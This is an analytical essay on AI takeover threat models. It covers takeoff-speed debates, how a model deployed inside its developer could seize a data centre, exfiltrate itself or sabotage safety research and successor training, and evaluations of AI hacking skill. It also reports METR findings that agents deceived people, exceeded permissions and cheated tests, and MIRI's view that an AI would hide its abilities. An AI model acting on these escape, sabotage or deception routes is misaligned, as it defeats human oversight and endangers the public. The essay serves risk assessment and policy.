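Much of the debate consisted of competing analogies. Yudkowsky's favourites included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the step from chimpanzees to humans, while Christiano preferred the Industrial Revolution and the steady improvement of chess programs. Alexander observes that there are enough analogies to support any conclusion. He also reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the disagreement was less absolute than it sounded.

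Christiano's position also doesn't rule out the capability route, because it requires earlier AI systems to be very valuable but doesn't require the most dangerous one to have customers. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20% of the US economy, and pointed out that wide adoption in this sense need not involve many people. Christiano's view mainly casts doubt on the idea that a takeover could happen before people stopped it, because they would already have seen similar systems at work and had some time to respond.

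Events since 2021 partly support each of them. Coding assistants have improved gradually and in public, as Christiano expected, and have become important products. But world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, although AI has become very capable. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking abilities, which shows that a prototype can be well ahead of products on the market in a dangerous skill. However, Anthropic had been selling earlier models for years, so outsiders could watch that skill develop.

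### Strength in speed

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, bases the argument on a superintelligence rather than a large population of human-level AIs. At a minimum, it compares such a system to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and so do nearly 200 years' worth of thinking in a week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity because it would have much better technology, just as a 21st-century army would against an 11th-century one.

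A sufficiently capable AI would have little need for commercial deployment. MIRI expects such an AI to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively or make itself impossible to dislodge. It could prepare several attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

However, 200 years of thinking would not necessarily produce 200 years of technology. MIRI accepts that inventions usually need testing, and compares the problem to shopping with a car that is 100 times faster, when the driver still has to sit in traffic and spend time in the store. Its answer is that a very fast thinker would run as few tests as it could, as engineers who design space probes already do by planning carefully and using simulations. This is reasonable for some kinds of engineering. But those engineers can trust their simulations because earlier scientists did the experiments behind them, and an AI trying to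 invent something really new might have no such data.

The other weak point is how quickly a superintelligence would appear. MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay at human level for long, because computers are much easier to enlarge and speed up than brains, and because AI could help to improve itself. MIRI also claims that once AI can do something at all, it almost immediately becomes vastly better at it than people. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the essay challenged this claim. Even a defender of the essay acknowledged that the wording was "hyperbolic", and that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all to far surpassing every human, while chess programs took about forty.

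The dispute matters because people could use the time before superintelligence to prepare. If AIs about as good as humans at most remote work existed for several years before any that were vastly better, it would be far more obvious than it is today that AI was very important. Researchers could study how human-level AIs misbehaved, try out remedies on them, and use them to do safety research and help guard against more capable AIs. One commenter estimated that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The commenter who first raised this objection still put the chance of a takeover at around 35%.

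Another commenter replied with a story about a city raising a dragon. While the dragon is small, its keepers can safely learn a lot about it. Eventually it will be able to burn down the city, and they will have to rely on what they learned from the young dragon without first testing it on the adult. The problem is the same whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years. The comparison shows that extra time doesn't guarantee success, but the lessons might still carry over, depending on how the weaker and stronger systems differ. The worst case would be an AI that had behaved well only because it lacked an opportunity to misbehave.

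The objection is stronger against MIRI's argument than against Karnofsky's. Karnofsky worries about human-level AIs, so the years people might use to prepare for superintelligence are also the years in which these AIs could become dangerous. The commenter agreed that they might be misaligned but thought people could probably control them. The extra time would be very valuable if that is right, but otherwise a takeover might begin before superintelligence exists.

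### Capability and power

The main opposing view is that capability does not turn into power so easily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but took decades. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that people will soon have to compete with.

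Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI research from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Research can move quickly while adoption remains slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals, regulators and others want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

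Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to takeover. They distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it is able to do, from its power, which is how far it can change the world. On this view, an AI may perform brilliantly in tests and still have very little power, because nobody has authorised it to do anything important. Before people trusted it with serious decisions, it would have to prove itself on less serious ones, and bad behaviour there would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would bring an overwhelming advantage, because humans owe much of their power to tools and will be able to use AI as a tool too. They therefore recommend keeping capability from turning into power by limiting what AI systems may do, monitoring them, and making society more resilient. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk.

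If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a skilled AI could exist before anyone bought it, but its capability alone would not be enough for a takeover because it would lack the permission it needed to gather resources.

An intruder doesn't need permission. Procurement rules, safety approvals and staff training can protect a hospital from a bad product, but they are not designed to stop someone from breaking into its computers. Human hackers regularly gain access without the owner's consent, and an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can do whatever the administrator could. The history of electricity is not much help here, because factories only got electric motors when their owners chose to install them. An AI deployed internally may also receive a lot of access before it has any public record of good behaviour, since a single company decides how much access to give it and has strong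 reasons to hurry.

This reply is convincing about access but much less so about power. A stolen password works only until somebody changes it. A chief executive's authority lasts longer because employees, banks and courts recognise it, but they would not go on recognising it in an AI that had stolen the executive's account. Stolen money can also be lost, since banks can freeze accounts and sometimes reverse payments. To keep what it had taken, an AI would need hardware, electricity and somebody to carry out repairs. It would then face many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because theft would not make factories any quicker to build.

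Defenders also have an advantage because they have permission to run AI tools openly on their own systems to find and fix flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in this way. They may not move quickly enough, though, especially in organisations that are slow to install fixes. Slow adoption could therefore hurt people as well as protect them, since a hospital that is cautious about giving power to AI may also be late to use AI to defend itself.

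Whether capability alone is enough depends largely on how many resources an AI would need before people could no longer stop it. People would have years to notice and respond if it had to build its own factories, but they might have far less time if stolen or rented computers were enough. Kokotajlo's argument implies that the AI could need quite few resources, because it would only have to keep its opponents from acting. But it would have to do this by influencing people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be vastly more persuasive than humans.

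Even in Karnofsky's story, the AI needs human allies as well as skill with computers to take over. Their help would be a kind of permission, but one much easier to get than the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The AI would need to win over only a few people with money, property or influence who were willing to keep a secret, rather than a regulator or a market.

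## What can an AI reach from inside its developer?

A developer can keep a powerful model largely to itself. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with only a few partners. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed another internal model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to ship. It is less obvious how such a model could become dangerous. Under economic dependence, customers supply an AI with hardware, passwords, money and work. A model without customers can get most of these from its developer.

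### What the developer provides

Karnofsky pointed out that the chips used to train a leading model can run a great many copies of it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI writes that training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the model takes a cluster of only a few. The developer has good reason to run many copies, because they can do its work.

That work gives agents access to the developer's code, training systems and computing power for experiments. Delaney and colleagues warn that this access increases the damage a misbehaving model could do, and that research at superhuman speed could strain people's ability to oversee it.

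An AI working inside its developer can also help make the next model, a role no ordinary customer can give it. It may write training code, produce training data or grade the answers that its successor learns from. Delaney and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could use this position to undermine safety research or shape later models, and that the effects could build up unnoticed. If the successor then went on sale, an AI that was never sold could affect millions of people through it.

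There are limits to what an AI could get this way. An AI company has money and data centres, but it doesn't command an army or run a country's power grid, and people can cut the electricity to its machines.

### Taking over the data centre

In 2022 an AI safety researcher argued that in the typical catastrophic act, an AI already working on its developer's software would gain control of the data centre it was running on. This is less dramatic than the single spectacular act people often imagine, such as releasing a plague. "Catastrophic" here means that the act would be unacceptable even if it happened very rarely and the AI did what people wanted the rest of the time.

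Stealing computers would be zero-sum, because it changes who controls them without adding any to the world, but it may be far easier than building them. An AI that took over the machines around it could skip the work of inventing something valuable and finding buyers, which it might have to do to earn its computing power honestly.

The AI would at first need secrecy rather than strength. If people couldn't see what was happening on the machines, it could build up its power slowly, through many small actions. At some point it would have to defend the data centre and suppress human opposition, which is much harder, and the argument doesn't assume that it could do this from the start.

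Another researcher objected that this picture was too narrow, since the AI might use computers elsewhere or persuade people to get hardware for it. The author largely agreed, and a year later considered an escape from the data centre about as likely as a takeover of it. The objector also expected things to go wrong sooner, with the most reckless developer giving its AI almost complete access, putting it in charge of its own training, and adding resources as long as it showed no open hostility. This would be a case of economic dependence inside a single company, with no break-in to detect.

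Both versions depend on what agents inside these companies can do, and on how closely anyone is watching them.

### METR's look inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the most direct public evidence on what an AI can reach from inside its developer. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly their models were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

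An agent's means are the harmful actions it is able to take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence about them from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts. Agents were doing a significant amount of engineering work. When it was easy to check whether software worked, they could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which an AI would need to hide inside a data centre.

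To assess motive, METR examined incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. These findings are fairly weak evidence of a motive for takeover, but better evidence that an agent might start something small without permission, since it could take extra computing power just to finish one task.

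An AI's opportunities inside its developer depend on the developer's safeguards. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. The best models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so the monitors could read it.

This evidence led METR to judge that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. Agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. In early 2026, an AI might therefore have begun to take over a data centre, but it probably could not have finished.

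METR acknowledges that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its own non-public information, it could have dropped out without METR announcing it. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant. To protect its working relationships, METR was slow to contest redactions, avoided comparing the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. Most of these weaknesses would tend to make the companies look safer, so they weaken the reassuring half of the conclusion more than the worrying half.

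METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, its home page listed an investigation of the Hugging Face hack and an assessment of research at Anthropic, but no second Frontier Risk Report. The finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust is now almost nine months old, and METR expected it to go out of date within months.

### Which of Anthropic's pathways need customers?

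Anthropic has published lists of the ways sabotage by a model could help bring about a later catastrophe. The first, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had nine "pathways". Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 each list eight, omitting the one about leaks. The table sorts the pathways by whether they require anyone outside the developer to be using the model.

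| Pathway | Does it need outside users? |
|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work across safety research | No |
| Sabotaging particular safety projects | No |
| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models | No |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | No |
| Leaking information to harm the developer (2025 list only) | No |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | No |
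| A lasting rogue deployment inside the developer | No |
| Sabotaging research at other well-funded AI developers | Yes, at those developers |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Yes, in those governments |

Seven of the nine pathways in the 2025 list, and six of the eight in the later lists, don't require the developer to have customers. The other two don't require a mass market, since one government contract might be enough.

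The count does not measure how likely each pathway is, and a developer may think first of its own systems. Most of the pathways are also fairly indirect, since only self-exfiltration and a rogue deployment would give the model resources of its own. The rest would mainly damage research, the developer or later models, so a different AI might benefit. This would be a strange takeover attempt, because the saboteur would have to care about the success of a successor that might not share its aims.

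Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its models has risen. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from its summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". The Next Web reports that Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low in February 2026, but raised it to low in its August report, which covers the period up to 15 July.

### Better models before any sale

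A model's access to a data centre is more worrying if the model is getting better at using it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a developer's own use of AI is now speeding up that improvement. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, by METR's account, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

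*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The size of the acceleration is less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

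People outside the company could easily have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, once internal models are added to the graph, progress no longer fits a single jump with Mythos and the old pace otherwise. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that reading. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next.) Some of the best evidence that internal use raises capability before a model is sold therefore comes from models that nobody outside the company could buy.

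Cotra, whose framework supplied the figures for Karnofsky's 300 million copies, has tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. The growth rate of a product is roughly the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Suppose that computing power and better methods had each contributed half of past growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

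0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

If methods had contributed two-thirds of past growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, and weights labour and computing power for experiments equally, so progress depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. Speeding up progress 2 to 3 times through labour alone therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the final guess to about 10, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day.

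Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but neither figure is reliable. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, and different assumptions would give a very different estimate. Staff estimates are also a poor check on Cotra's. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

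An estimate based on the amount of code is lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. If coding is half of the job, the same kind of formula gives a speedup of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with other work, or lower if agents write longer or worse code than people do.

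Anthropic still needed human researchers in October 2026. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". Researchers who take part in the work have some chance of noticing when something is wrong with it. But METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the researchers may not be needed for much longer. The public can't check this part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

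### Which rules apply before release?

Much of the outside scrutiny of a model happens at launch. METR describes the current standard as assessing the risks of a single model when it is publicly deployed, and prefers to assess whole companies at regular intervals. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect that some models will never leave their developers, and rules that take effect at release would miss those models.

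Some newer rules do cover internal use, according to an April 2026 account by Delaney and colleagues. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which have substantially the same text, require developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review their safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

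These laws require developers to write a plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for what the plan must achieve. A company could therefore comply by following a weak plan.

European Union law is less clear. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from their development and use, but isn't explicit about whether this includes use inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out a way to comply with the Act, defines "use" to include use by the developer and counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Companies that sign the Code must guard against self-exfiltration and sabotage by their own models, and tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or test others. Companies that don't sign aren't bound by the Code, but must still show that they comply with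 the Act.

Developers have also made their own promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes protections for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that hold up against misaligned models as well as malicious people, including insiders. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has a threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

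Anthropic's framework also has a threshold for the speed of research. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company does not have to sell the AI to reach it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

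A rule of this kind depends on how accurately the developer reports on itself. METR found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said that the public version of the August report understated how much progress was accelerating.

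Outsiders know about these errors because Anthropic let METR look for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. A developer with more to hide could decline to invite outside reviewers.

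Barnett wants governments to step in earlier, before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. A country could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of such a model, because the weights of even the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett's category also includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous one, so a model could qualify because of its value to its own developer. But a government would have to judge this before the model existed, largely from how much computing power the developer planned to use. That measure would soon become unreliable, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites.

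## How good are AI systems at breaking into computers?

Computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, but testers can measure its hacking skill directly by giving it a target and checking whether it gets in. Their results bear on the argument's second premise, that a skilled AI can get access nobody granted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now has trouble building targets that are hard enough. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated network the first time it tested them.

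### What the tests measure

Capture-the-flag challenges are an inexpensive way to test a model's individual skills, but they have become less informative as agents have improved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people spent up to eight hours on some of the harder challenges, with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically trained people found them very difficult. With today's agents, people with no security expertise can solve all of the challenges used in the experiment.

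In exploit benchmarks, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. This takes expertise, but the benchmarks don't test whether the model can discover flaws, and its training data may include descriptions of the flaw.

Cyber ranges test an intrusion from start to finish. Their designers usually plant a way in, so they know the task is possible.

The most realistic tests use current commercial or open-source software with no planted flaws. A low score on these tests is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a flaw that an expert would have spotted, or the software may have had few flaws to find.

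### From single challenges to whole networks

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner exercises, and before April 2025 none could complete an expert-level challenge. By April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

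AISI also ran Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a small company's network. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say how it would do against good defences.

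AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint scored 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3. The checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's industrial control range. A model's hacking skill can therefore rise substantially without a new product launch, and people who only follow launches would miss the change.

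AI systems also perform better in attacks when they use more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's two early ranges, varying how many tokens (small chunks of text) each model could read or write. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no technical skill to get this improvement. For the capability route, this suggests a possible feedback loop, because an AI that broke into computers and used them to run itself could use more computing power for the next break-in.

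### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was too easy to show whether AI could get through strong defences, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the computer systems of a fictional firm whose research is commercially sensitive (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and has no deliberately planted way in.

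The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

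The models also used methods that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This is stronger evidence for the second premise than another high score on familiar problems, because a model that only repeated known attacks would fail wherever defenders had prepared for them.

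The result has many caveats. The most serious is that no person or AI was watching the network for intruders or responding to them, though it did run automated protection software. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. The goal was also narrow. The test required only taking over the research area, not finding valuable data there, keeping access for months or doing damage.

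AISI had also misconfigured part of the network, so the models could reach protected internal systems sooner than intended. This makes the result less impressive, but it can hardly explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. These differences from a real network could have made it either easier or harder to break into. A large network gives an intruder more to search through, but intruders often get in through neglected machines and careless employees.

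AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use, because it tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This caveat matters a great deal for misuse, since a customer would have to get past those safeguards first. It matters less for the capability route, because a developer may run versions without safeguards in its own tests, and training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its ability to carry them out.

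In other ways the tests may understate what the models can do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, and plans to test other companies' models.

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. It expects defenders could usually detect such attacks, and it cautions against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also says that an organisation's risk analysis from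 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

This reading is careful, and even its milder claim supports the second premise. An AI looking for computers to use can choose its targets, so it wouldn't need to break into the best-defended networks if it could break into enough others.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The tasks are narrow hacking challenges, and their length is AISI's estimate of how long each would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

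In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference is large. Over a year, a quantity that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8 times, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to about eight and a half hours takes five doublings, or nearly two years at the February rate. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend and six tasks is a small sample. AISI did not know whether the two models reflected a faster trend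 or a single jump.

The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the tasks can't show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on its ranges, which understates the models' abilities. Removing any single model from the data still leaves the pre-Mythos estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

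A study by the safety research company Lyptus Research found a similar pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimates that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months when measured from 2019. Lyptus tested ten professional security experts for comparison and used a success rate of 50% rather than 80%, so its time horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, but both studies show the doubling time getting shorter.

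These skills also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, used to trail the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal hacking tests. AISI now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months, so the NCSC expects open models to reach roughly the skill shown in Zero Energy during 2027.

The gap may be wider for the hardest tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that this Chinese model did not produce a complete exploit for any of 41 known browser flaws, while the strongest models in the comparison did so for 20 on average. But a dangerous open-weight model would not need to escape from its developer, because copies would already be running on other people's computers.

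### Old flaws, new flaws and real products

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in a web browser component. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

OpenAI doubted that the perfect score meant much, because the model may have learned about old flaws from its training data (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one, and used that instead. Remembering an old flaw helps an attacker whose target has not installed the fix, but it is weak evidence that the model could get into a system with no known flaws.

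OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The model scored only 39.0% on this test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

Memorisation may not explain the whole gap between 100% and 39.0%. The older benchmark takes a model's best result from five attempts and gives partial credit for intermediate steps, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. The comparison between the two models on recent flaws is more useful, because both took the same test and neither could have memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra's score was more than three times as high. Without being asked, it also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. On ExploitGym, another benchmark of known flaws, its lead was smaller, at 42.4% to 30.3%.

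Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
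| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very accurate. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the "easy" challenges than on any others except Elite. Tasks that are difficult for people evidently aren't always difficult for AI. The Elite challenges did prove too hard for both models, but a future model might be able to solve them without first mastering all the lower levels.

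GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during these tests, including some in widely used software and up-to-date mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Not all of them would be enough on their own to take over a computer. For example, Irregular had switched off an important protection in one browser it tested, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked "fully hardened targets".

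### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines High and Critical risk levels. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

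OpenAI had rated the cyber capabilities of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

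For nearly four weeks, OpenAI had an in-house model that it thought might be critically dangerous and that no customer could use. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned model could cause cyber harm "even in the absence of a malicious user", during development as well as after release.

OpenAI's published evidence is narrower than the definition. Its experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a remarkable result, but two targets are not "many", and Irregular's outside tests did not cover fully hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI may also have relied on evidence it cannot safely publish, since describing unfixed flaws in detail would help attackers.

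The public evidence for the second condition is stronger, although it came later. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra received only a goal and devised its own way through a network with strong defences. Constantin writes that AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. No defenders were present, though, so a sceptic could still say that the network was not well protected in practice.

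OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, which is usually a reason for suspicion. But the rating delayed parts of the model's development and release and required expensive safeguards, so the company had some reason to avoid it. Although a reputation for building the most powerful models can be good for business, AISI's tests make it hard to dismiss the rating as marketing.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

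Most of the flaws in these tests are programming mistakes, which a software company can correct with an update. A weakness in cryptography can be far harder to fix. Cryptographic methods keep messages secret and prove that software or a payment instruction comes from the right person. If the mathematics behind one of these methods is unsound, every product that uses it may need a replacement, even if the programmers made no errors.

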